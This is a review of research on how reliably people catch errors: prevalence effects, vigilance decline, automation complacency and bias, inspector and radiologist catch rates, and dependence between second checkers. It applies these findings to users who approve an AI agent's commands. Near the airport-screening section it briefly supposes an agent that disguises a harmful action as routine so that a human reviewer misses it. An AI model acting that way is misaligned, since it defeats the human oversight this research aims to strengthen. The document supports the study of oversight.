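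Fleck and Mitroff's data do not establish their conclusion that the chance to correct an answer eliminates the prevalence effect. The miss rate in the second group still rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten observers a real increase of that size could fail to reach statistical significance. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Slowing people down also helps less than we would expect if haste were the main problem. In another experiment by Wolfe's group, observers who received "speeding tickets" for fast answers still missed many rare targets.

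Fleck and Mitroff did not expect slips to matter much in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which had found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. However, that study measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which, like d′, leaves out the criterion. Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. The later results from the American clinic are also hard to explain by hasty keystrokes.

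Slips probably matter more when people approve an agent's commands, since a single keystroke can start a command that the user cannot take back.

### How do observers know that errors are rare?

In most of the early laboratory experiments, observers learned after every picture whether they had been right, and this feedback affects the results. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People who received feedback then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue, as the prevalence effect predicts, while people who received none called more of them blue.

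Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter to avoid them. People without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", and may compensate by answering "yes" more often. The reversal did not always occur, because in a second experiment with shapes, observers who had first done the task with feedback stayed strict after the feedback stopped.

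In the meta-analysis, feedback after every picture enlarged the criterion shift by almost one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues also describe two applied tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying immature blood cells, in which rarity made observers more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn what they missed.

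Screening radiologists do not receive a verdict on each case, yet the American radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic. They presumably knew how rare cancer is from training and long experience, without needing such verdicts. Users who approve an agent's commands do not receive verdicts either, but they see the work continue without trouble after each approval. They could learn from this that errors are rare, though nobody appears to have tested it.

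### When missing errors is the best policy

Evans and colleagues consider the prevalence effect adaptive in most natural circumstances, because an apparent sighting of something very rare is usually a mistake. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how much evidence an observer should require before reporting a sighting.

Let p be the prevalence, and measure the evidence from the midpoint between the average correct item and the average error. An item with evidence x is then e^(d′x) times as likely to occur among errors as among correct items. The observer should flag it if the expected cost of letting it through exceeds the expected cost of flagging it, which puts the best criterion at:

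c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

Take an observer with a d′ of 2.5. If half of the items are wrong and the two mistakes cost the same, the best criterion is 0, and the observer catches about 89% of the errors. At a prevalence of 1%, an observer who wants as many correct verdicts as possible should raise the criterion to ln(99)/2.5, or about 1.84. The catch rate then falls to about 28%, with no loss of skill or effort. For 10,000 items, of which 100 are wrong, the results are:

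| | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral criterion (c = 0)** | 89 | 11 | about 1,050 | about 1,060 |
| **Most correct verdicts (c = 1.84)** | 28 | 72 | about 10 | about 82 |
| **Approve everything** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The strict observer makes far fewer mistakes than the neutral one, but only slightly fewer than someone who approves everything without reading it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same reasoning gives a criterion of 2.76, and the observer catches about 6.5% of errors.

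The best criterion changes when misses are more serious than false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as serious, that exactly offsets the 99 correct items for every error, and the best criterion returns to 0. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the neutral observer's mistakes then total about 2,090 units and the strict observer's about 7,160. If a miss is only ten times as serious as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0.92, and an observer who uses it misses 37% of the errors.

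The formula weighs the consequences of each mistake for the observer, which may differ from the consequences for everyone else. A user who refuses a harmless command holds up their own work immediately. If they approve a harmful one, the damage may appear much later or fall on somebody else. A high criterion can be a sensible response to these incentives, and so can a quick glance, since careful reading takes time and almost never finds anything. Competent people can therefore be expected to miss some errors when their employer counts delays but rarely traces damage back to an approval.

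People seem to adjust their criterion roughly in line with the formula. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, observers who could not correct their answers had a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, calculated from their average miss and false-alarm rates. Their criterion rose by about 0.8 between the 50% and 2% conditions, while a rise of about 1.0 would have maximised correct verdicts. These figures are rough because the observers raised very few false alarms.

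Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, however. Fleck and Mitroff had told these observers that it was imperative not to miss a tool and warned them not to answer "no" automatically. But at every prevalence, their criterion for reporting a tool was stricter than would have been optimal even if misses and false alarms had mattered equally. Rewards may work better than instructions. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried unequal rewards than when all rewards were the same. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger influence.

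## Do people check less when the machine has been reliable?

The volunteers in the experiments on rare targets had to do the whole search themselves. Someone who supervises a machine can choose how closely to check it, and a long run of good results gives them a reason to check less.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in process industries such as chemical production. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. The controller uses more measurements than a person can, and works faster, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling them.

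Bainbridge also argued that operators will not watch a controller effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional remedy is to make them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the controller instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

She also expected operators to lose the skills they would need to take over. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users of AI agents may likewise gradually lose the critical thinking and expertise that oversight requires.

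Bainbridge did not run an experiment. She based her case partly on Mackworth's work, from which she concluded that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. The later studies of mammogram readers suggest that she overstated this. Psychologists tested her separate claim, about trust in a reliable controller, ten years after she made it.

### Steady and changing reliability

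*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. Participants had to keep a moving marker on target by hand and manage the aircraft's fuel while an automatic routine monitored a set of gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

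For some participants, the routine consistently detected either about 88% of malfunctions or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught about 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability kept changing, but about 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

This design partly separates complacency from the other two effects. Both groups watched for the same length of time, so time on watch alone cannot explain the difference. Rarity is not an obvious explanation either, because the constant condition included people with the poor routine, who had many failures to find.

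That last fact also complicates the usual reading of the experiment, that people stop checking a machine because it is good. Participants whose routine had constant reliability did badly as a group, even though for some of them the routine missed nearly half of the malfunctions. Perhaps people form an impression of a machine early and stop updating it if nothing changes. Alternating reliability may also have helped by giving participants a burst of failures in every other ten-minute period, which would remind them to look at the gauges.

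When participants had only the gauges to monitor, the routine's reliability made no difference. They caught failures very efficiently, so they could evidently see them. Reliability probably made no difference because they had no other task to spend the time on. When participants also have tracking and fuel management to do, looking at the gauges takes time away from those tasks, which get worse immediately if neglected, so participants who trust the routine have a reason to look at the gauges less.

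Half an hour of monitoring may be too short to show the full problem, because people can also distract themselves. In a study by Casner and Schooler, pilots monitoring a flight reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the times they were asked when nothing interrupted them. According to UC Santa Barbara, they missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to monitor. These were expected events in a normal flight, which should have been easier to catch than an unexpected failure.

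Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment failed far more often than most real automation does. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman ran a more realistic test in which the automation failed only once per session. Participants were less likely to notice the failure when it came near the end of the half-hour session than near the beginning, and having other tasks to do made it harder to notice.

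By the time a late failure occurs, people have been monitoring for longer and have also seen the machine work faultlessly for longer. Comparing early and late failures therefore cannot separate the effects of fatigue from those of trust. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code has the same weakness. Its testers were also trying to complete a programming task, and competing work of this kind seems to make people complacent.

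### Drivers of partly automated cars

A partly automated car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch for hazards the car cannot handle. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had participants watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. Participants detected far fewer hazards as the drive went on, and they reacted more slowly. In a follow-up experiment, drivers' ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21% over 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

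In the first experiment, Greenlee and colleagues set out to test for a vigilance decrement, and they found one. The result is much weaker evidence of complacency, because people who watch for rare hazards for 40 minutes might get worse at it whether or not they trust the car. The participants also described the monitoring as demanding and stressful, so they were hardly relaxing while the car drove.

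According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, researchers measured vigilance in people driving a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, both manually and with partial automation. Vigilance declined more with the automation on, and the decline varied considerably between vehicles. Automation therefore seems to add to the effect of time at the wheel, but boredom from having little to do could explain this as easily as trust in the car.

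### When checking less is sensible

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to blaming such failures on complacency. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argued that using the word blames the operator for missing a signal when the fault may lie in the design of the system. Their main point was that even someone who divides their time perfectly between several things to watch will miss failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere.

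A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let each look at the machine cost g in lost time on other work. Failures occur at a rate of λ per minute, and each does damage D per minute until the supervisor notices it. If the supervisor looks every s minutes, a failure lasts s/2 minutes on average before they see it, and the total cost per minute is:

g/s + λDs/2

This cost is lowest when:

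s = √(2g / λD)

Suppose a minute of unnoticed failure is 20 times as bad as having to make one check. If the machine fails once every ten minutes on average, the supervisor should check it once a minute. If it fails a hundred times less often, the supervisor should check it once every ten minutes.

Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as caught only if the supervisor notices it within a minute. The first machine's supervisor catches every failure, and the second's catches one in ten. The second supervisor is checking as often as they should, even though they look complacent. If the second machine's failures were also a hundred times as damaging as the first's, its supervisor should go back to checking every minute.

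The calculation assumes that one look always reveals a failure and that the supervisor knows how often failures occur. The second assumption is often false. Someone who has watched a machine work for an hour without trouble can hardly tell whether it fails once every two hours or once every two hundred. They may misjudge the machine and check too little, even if they are trying hard to divide their time well.

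To show that people check too little, researchers need to measure checking directly, for example by tracking eye movements or counting how often a supervisor opens an agent's log. They then have to work out how often the supervisor should look, given the likely damage and the value of the supervisor's other work, and show that the supervisor looks less often than that. If people didn't check more after learning that the machine had become less reliable or its failures more harmful, that would also suggest they check too little.

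Bagheri and Jamieson attempted this kind of analysis in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with how participants had behaved in an earlier experiment. In their model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation fell short of this strategy, dividing their attention less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

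Eye tracking also counts against a simple link between reliability and neglect. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention fairly equally between the displays and caught failures at much the same rate on each. They caught fewer failures when their workload was heavier. They also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because only a false alarm draws attention to itself. However, people who monitor all three displays in one session may not learn which is the most reliable, and even the best display was wrong far more often than systems that people normally leave to run by themselves.

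There is good evidence that people miss more of a machine's failures when they have other work and its performance seems constant. The evidence that they check less than they should is weaker. Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own at risk, so careful reading may not have been worth the effort for them, although a company relying on their approval would have wanted much more of it.

### Trusting the machine over the evidence

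People who look at the evidence may still side with the machine, a tendency called automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and complacency.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot misses an engine fault because no warning light came on. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the system recommended it. An omission error can be hard to tell from complacency, because the pilot may not have looked at the gauges, or may have seen them and trusted the warning system instead. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

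Researchers have found complacency among experts as well as novices, and report that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, as well as teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Radiologists, for instance, sometimes follow wrong suggestions from an AI system. Changing the work itself seems more promising than telling people to be careful. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that people monitored automation better when the experimenters varied which tasks it performed.

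### Teachers and wrong grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people defer to a machine even when they can easily see that it is wrong. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggested mark was always wrong, because half of the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved 2.

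The researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then gave a mark of their own. The table shows how far, on average, these marks were from the correct one. A teacher who left the suggested mark unchanged would be 3 points out.

| | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
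| **Too harsh (5 instead of 8)** | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| **Too lenient (5 instead of 2)** | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought the suggestion came from an AI system gave marks further from the correct one. The gap between their marks and the correct mark was 22% larger after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the teachers' subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

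When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues also analyzed the two cases together and found that the effect of the AI label depended significantly on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, which is stronger evidence that the cases really differ.

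Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The data only partly support this. In a statistical analysis of the harsh marks, teachers' ratings of the marker's ability accounted for most of the effect of the AI label. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI system as less able than the human colleague, for harsh and lenient marks alike, which does not fit well with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it was more competent. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choices.

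The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but there was no sign that familiarity with technology protected teachers from the error.

Each teacher saw only one mark, so they had no chance to learn whether the AI system was reliable. The experiment is therefore evidence of automation bias, but it provides little evidence about how a good track record affects checking. The labelled answers made the correct mark much easier to work out than it would be in most real grading. Even so, teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were off by 1.4 points on average, nearly half of the original error. The AI label added about 0.3 points to that, so most of the remaining error was not due to the label.

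## How many defects do industrial inspectors catch, and what does a second check add?

Factory and aircraft inspectors usually judge a part without first seeing a machine's verdict on it, so their catch rates measure how trained people perform without automation bias. A common rule of thumb is that inspectors catch about 80% of defects, but measured rates vary widely. A second inspector can add much less than simple arithmetic would predict.

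### Where the 80% figure comes from

In See's study, *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the "industry average of 80%" that See cites, but they also rejected 35% of the good parts.

The 80% average seems to come from a 1975 book edited by Drury and Fox, which See and colleagues cite for error rates of 20–30% in most inspection tasks. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) gives the same range when summarising Sandia National Laboratories' *Visual inspection* (2012), a review of research since the 1950s. If all of these errors were misses, inspectors would catch 70–80% of defects, so the popular figure is the top of that range. The range covers many different products and does not separate misses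 from false alarms, although misses are usually more common.

An average of this kind is a poor guide to any particular task. See and colleagues report error rates as low as one in a thousand for very simple accept-or-reject decisions. Inspectors using liquid penetrant, a dye that seeps into surface cracks, find only about half of the flaws. Even within See's experiment on small foil tabs, accuracy in early results ranged from roughly 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect.

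The catch rate also depends on how common defects are. The psychologist Douglas Harris found in 1968 that inspectors became less accurate as the defect rate fell, an early example of the prevalence effect. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* warns against treating inspectors' error rates as constant, because they change with the quality and complexity of the incoming items. Some modern factories produce about one defect per million items. Drury considers human inspection ineffective at such low rates, and these factories instead monitor the production process for changes that make defects more likely.

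### Inspectors on a Boeing 737

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested inspectors under more realistic conditions for its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days examining a Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. The averages below cover all the inspectors who did each task.

| Defects | How researchers knew about them | Average catch rate |
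|---|---|---|
| **24 cracked tie-clips (brackets inside the fuselage) among 98** | Eddy-current tests, which use electricity to reveal cracks in metal | 70% |
| **117 cracks beside rivets** | Test panels containing cracks of known length | 46% |
| **13 obvious flaws on the aircraft** | Plainly visible once located | 72% |
| **49 other cracks on the aircraft** | At least one inspector reported each crack | 32% |

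The last figure is too high because it leaves out any cracks that every inspector missed. The low figure for the rivets includes many cracks shorter than those airlines expect visual inspection to find, and missing these would not necessarily make an aircraft unsafe.

Inspectors differed greatly. The best found 21 of the 24 cracked tie-clips and the worst found 12. On the rivet panels, inspectors found between 22 and 77 cracks. Doing well on one of these tasks did not predict doing well on the other, which makes it hard to pick out good inspectors in advance. Studies of more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners likewise found no test or group of tests that explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

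Training and experience helped only modestly in a related FAA experiment. Twelve qualified inspectors found 53% of the cracked rivets, while 12 mechanics and other maintenance workers found 44%. The inspectors also raised slightly more false alarms, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Some apparent misses may have been deliberate. All 12 inspectors found a crack that had severed part of the aircraft's frame, but only three reported another clearly visible crack about five inches away. One inspector said there was no point in looking further, since mechanics would have to repair the whole frame anyway. If the inspector was right about the repair, missing the second crack would not matter.

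The airline inspectors wrongly flagged only about 4% of the good tie-clips, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3. See's inspectors caught a larger share of defects, but their d′ was only about 1.4. If they had rejected only 4% of good parts, they would have caught about 37% of the defective ones.

### Searching and deciding

The FAA used videotapes of the rivet inspections to separate search failures from wrong decisions. If an inspector paused at a rivet and moved their head or flashlight for a better view, the researchers concluded that the inspector had found something and was deciding what it was.

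Inspectors missed more cracked rivets by failing to notice them than by misjudging them. The 11 inspectors with usable videotapes noticed only 52% of the cracked rivets on average, but correctly reported 84% of those they noticed. Two of them made no wrong decisions and still missed about half of the cracked rivets.

One inspector noticed 49% of the cracked rivets in the test panels, about as many as most of his colleagues, but reported only 44% of those he noticed. Yet he found 12 of the 13 obvious flaws on the real aircraft. The FAA suggests that the cracks in the test panels did not look as he expected. Seeded errors can therefore make someone's catch rate look too low if they differ from the errors that person has learned to recognise.

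A simple formula describes how searching for longer affects the chance of finding a defect. If the inspector is equally likely to find it in each moment of searching, then:

P(found by time t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the average time an inspector would take to find a defect if they never gave up. With τ = 10 seconds, the inspector finds about 39% of defects within 5 seconds, 63% within 10 and 86% within 20. If they correctly reject 90% of the defects they find, they catch about 78% of all defects with 20 seconds of searching.

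The formula describes an inspector who looks around at random, returning to some places before reaching others. Someone who covered the part at the same speed without looking anywhere twice would find half the defects in 5 seconds and all in 10. In *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), 60 students stopped searching at times that closely matched a model of systematic search. The formula may therefore underestimate how many defects methodical searchers find, although the airline inspectors still failed to notice many cracks when they worked at their own pace.

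How long should an inspector keep looking? *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies in which working faster affected accuracy in similar ways, whatever the product. It also proposes choosing the speed that makes the most economic sense. Under the random formula, the inspector should stop when the expected benefit of another second no longer covers its cost. If p is the prevalence and each escaped defect costs as much as D seconds of the inspector's time, the best search time for rare defects is approximately:

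t = τ × ln(pD/τ)

Suppose τ is again 10 seconds and an escaped defect costs as much as 10,000 seconds of inspection, or nearly three hours. If 1% of parts are defective, the inspector should search each part for about 23 seconds and will find 90% of the defects. If 0.2% are defective, the best search time is 7 seconds, and the inspector will find half of them. At 0.1%, searching isn't worth the time. Quitting sooner when targets are rare, as laboratory volunteers do, can therefore be economical.

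### Adding a second inspector

The effect of a second inspector depends partly on how a company combines the two verdicts. Two inspectors who perform like those in See's experiment, and whose errors are unrelated, would together catch 98% of the defective parts but reject 58% of the good ones if either could reject a part. If both had to agree to reject a part, they would catch 72% of the defective parts and reject 12% of the good ones.

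See tested a partial second check, in which another inspector re-examined only the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. The completed experiment showed that this was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy, although early results had looked promising. One weakness is that the second inspector never sees defects that the first confidently passed.

A second inspector who checks everything the first has passed avoids this weakness but has fewer defects to find. Suppose 5% of parts are defective and the first inspector catches 80% of them without rejecting any good parts. About 1% of the parts that reach the second inspector are then defective. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) identifies this lower defect rate as a limit on reinspection, because people detect a smaller share of the defects at each later stage.

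### How nuclear engineers model two checkers

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have to estimate how often a checker will miss another worker's mistake. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out in draft. The final edition appeared in 1983 and gives these probabilities that a checker will miss an error:

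| Type of check | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|
| **Routine check with written materials** | 10% |
| **Routine check without written materials** | 20% |
| **Special one-off check, when something has alerted the checker** | 5% |
| **Check that requires active participation, such as taking a measurement** | 1% |
| **Second checker on a routine task** | 50% |

The handbook's values are largely expert judgement and have an uncertainty factor of five, so the 10% could be anywhere from 2% to 50%. The second checker's miss rate is set high because second checkers are expected to rely on the first.

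THERP also has a general method for adjusting the probability of one failure when another has already occurred. If a checker normally misses a share k of errors, the probability that they miss an error the first checker has also missed is:

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = a + (1 − a)k

The weight *a* is the degree of dependence. It ranges from 0, where the first checker's miss makes no difference to the second, to 1, where the second checker misses everything the first did. Analysts choose one of five levels by judging factors such as how closely the two tasks are related and how soon one follows the other. The table applies the five levels to two checkers who each miss 20% of errors.

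| Dependence | Weight a | Second checker misses, given that the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| **Low** | 1/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| **Moderate** | 1/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| **High** | 1/2 | 60% | 12% |
| **Complete** | 1 | 100% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 200. The second checker would catch 160 of these with zero dependence between the two checkers, 80 with high dependence and none with complete dependence.

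The choice of dependence level matters even more when the checkers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors, two independent checkers both miss one in 10,000. At moderate dependence, they both miss about 15 in 10,000, so an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate escaped errors by a factor of about 15.

The weights are also judgements. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Yet engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

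Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from the mistakes of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, well above THERP's low and moderate levels. But each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials, in which just one or two students failed both actions. Because every pair had at least one such double failure, the estimates could hardly have shown low dependence. The students were also carrying out successive steps of a procedure, not checking someone else's work, so the results may not apply to inspectors.

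The FAA's results offer a more direct estimate, because the inspectors examined the same aircraft separately. On average, an inspector missed 59% of the aircraft's 64 flaws, two of which were cracks described in the written instructions. If inspectors' misses were unrelated, two inspectors would both miss 35% of the flaws. Across all possible pairs, both inspectors missed an average of 41%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.22, between THERP's moderate and high levels. The true dependence was probably greater, because the list omits most flaws that nobody noticed.

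These inspectors could not have influenced one another, so they probably tended to miss the same flaws because some were harder to find than others. If half of a factory's defects are easy to find, with a miss rate of 5%, and the other half are hard, with a miss rate of 35%, each inspector misses 20% overall. Two inspectors who work independently will both miss 0.25% of the easy defects and 12.25% of the hard ones, an average of 6.25%. This is almost exactly what THERP predicts for moderate dependence, although neither inspector knows what the other has done.

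The obvious flaws on the Boeing fit this explanation. Two were near the severed frame, and some inspectors may have chosen not to report them. Inspectors missed 21% of the other 11. Both members of a pair missed about 4%, as expected if their misses were independent. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second inspector helps most with occasional lapses and least with defects that are hard for anyone to see.

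A second check that uses different evidence can help with those hard defects. Most of the airline inspectors needed a crack beside a rivet to be 0.16 to 0.36 inches long before they found it 90% of the time. Eddy-current testing typically reached the same catch rate at about 0.1 inches. Similarly, a second person who reads the same log of an AI agent's work may miss an error that running the agent's code would reveal.

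### Weapons hidden from airport screeners

Covert tests at airports have found much lower catch rates. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, a catch rate of 4% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 12%). *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported a failure rate of around 80% in later tests, citing a source familiar with the classified results.

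A factory defect appears wherever the production process leaves it, but a smuggler can choose an object and a hiding place that screeners are likely to miss. In 2013 the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, called his agency's own testers "super terrorists" because they knew its procedures so well. But testers may not need much expertise. The inspector general said the auditors who carried out the 2015 tests had no specialised background or training, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*.

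The tests also measure more than whether a person can recognise a weapon. In one of the 2015 tests, a metal detector sounded an alarm, but the screener who then did the pat-down missed a fake explosive taped to the investigator's back. In its summary of the 2017 tests, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) identified weaknesses in the equipment and procedures as well as in the screeners' performance. The published results don't include false alarms, so they can't be used to calculate the screeners' sensitivity.

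Factory inspection is therefore the closer comparison for an AI agent's accidental mistakes. Covert tests are more relevant when someone has hijacked an agent, or when the agent tries to disguise a harmful action as a routine one.

Covert tests can also overstate the catch rate if screeners recognise the testers. In a programme Zenko describes, TSA staff at local airports originally ran the tests. Some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners did not know. When outside contractors took over at 40 airports, screeners did worse, which suggested that the earlier results had been too good. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the TSA still could not ensure the quality of tests run by airport staff, even after redesigning the process.

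## How much does a second reader add in radiology, and what if the first reader is a machine?

Breast screening provides some of the clearest evidence on what a second check adds, because many European programmes have two readers examine every woman's mammograms.

### What a second reader finds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each one, and the second could not see the first's verdict. The programme recalled a woman for further tests if either reader thought she needed them.

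| | First reader alone | Both readers | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women recalled** | 2,928 | 3,540 | 612 |
| **Cancers found** | 616 | 698 | 82 |
| **False alarms** | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%. For each additional cancer, the second reader did about 1,200 readings and raised 6.5 false alarms, whereas the first reader raised 3.8 false alarms per cancer found. Screening cost €66 per woman in 2014, and less than 10% of that paid for the radiologists. If the two readings cost the same, the second cost at most about €4,000 per additional cancer, not counting the further tests for the 612 women.

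A programme could also find more cancers by telling a single reader to recall women more readily. Based on the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion, one reader would have to recall about 4.7% of healthy women to catch as many cancers as the Dutch pairs did, compared with only 2.9% for the pairs.

To estimate what share of the first reader's misses the second reader caught, we also need to count the cancers that both missed. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) in the two years after screening. Six more cancers were found because the mammographers who took the images thought they looked suspicious and a supervising radiologist agreed. By this count, the first reader missed 250 cancers and the second caught 82 of them, or 33%.

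The first reader caught 71% of all the cancers, so an equally good second reader whose misses were unrelated to the first's would have found about 178 of the 250, many more than the second reader actually found. In the nuclear engineers' formula, the result corresponds to a dependence weight of about 0.54, slightly above the level they call high. The most likely reason, as with the aircraft inspectors, is that some cancers are hard for anyone to see. Both radiologists could also see the mammographer's opinion, which may have swayed them in the same direction.

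The 33% figure could be too high or too low. Many interval cancers were probably invisible at screening or had not yet begun to grow. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI system on past mammograms from 115,973 British women, and it flagged 25% of those who later had an interval cancer (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). If only a quarter of the Dutch interval cancers were visible, the second reader caught about 64% of the visible cancers that the first had missed.

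The Dutch count leaves out missed cancers that are not found until the next screening round. When Kelly and colleagues included such cancers, the first reader's catch rate in Britain was only 44%. Coolen and colleagues also point out that radiologists might read differently without a colleague to catch their mistakes. If Dutch first readers took less care because someone else would look, the second reader was partly making up for that lost care.

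The cancers that only the second reader found may also have been less dangerous on average. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the invasive cancers the first reader found. Some small, low-grade cancers would never have harmed the woman, and finding them can lead to needless treatment.

### When the second reader can see the first verdict

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data from CO-OPS, the English trial that varied the order in which second readers went through a batch. The screening software can hide the first reader's verdict from the second reader, and did so for 34% of the 1,119,191 women in the analysis. When the two readers disagreed, the case went to arbitration, where a third reader or a group made the final decision.

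| | First verdict hidden | First verdict visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Second reader recalls, after the first recalled** | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| **Second reader recalls, after the first did not** | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| **Women recalled after arbitration** | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| **Recalled women found to have cancer** | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| **Estimated catch rate** | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The first two rows are estimates from a statistical model, for women attending their first screening. When second readers could see the first reader's verdict, more healthy women went for tests, but the catch rate did not change. The estimates suggest that second readers copied some of their colleagues' recalls but none of their passes. A copied recall usually skips arbitration, where someone might have dismissed it, and this would explain the extra tests.

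The comparison is not randomised, and most centres used only one method, either hiding the first reader's verdict from the second reader or showing it. First readers also recalled fewer women when the software was going to hide their verdict, even though they had no earlier verdict to copy, so the centres probably differed in other ways. Still, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recalls at the six centres that used both methods.

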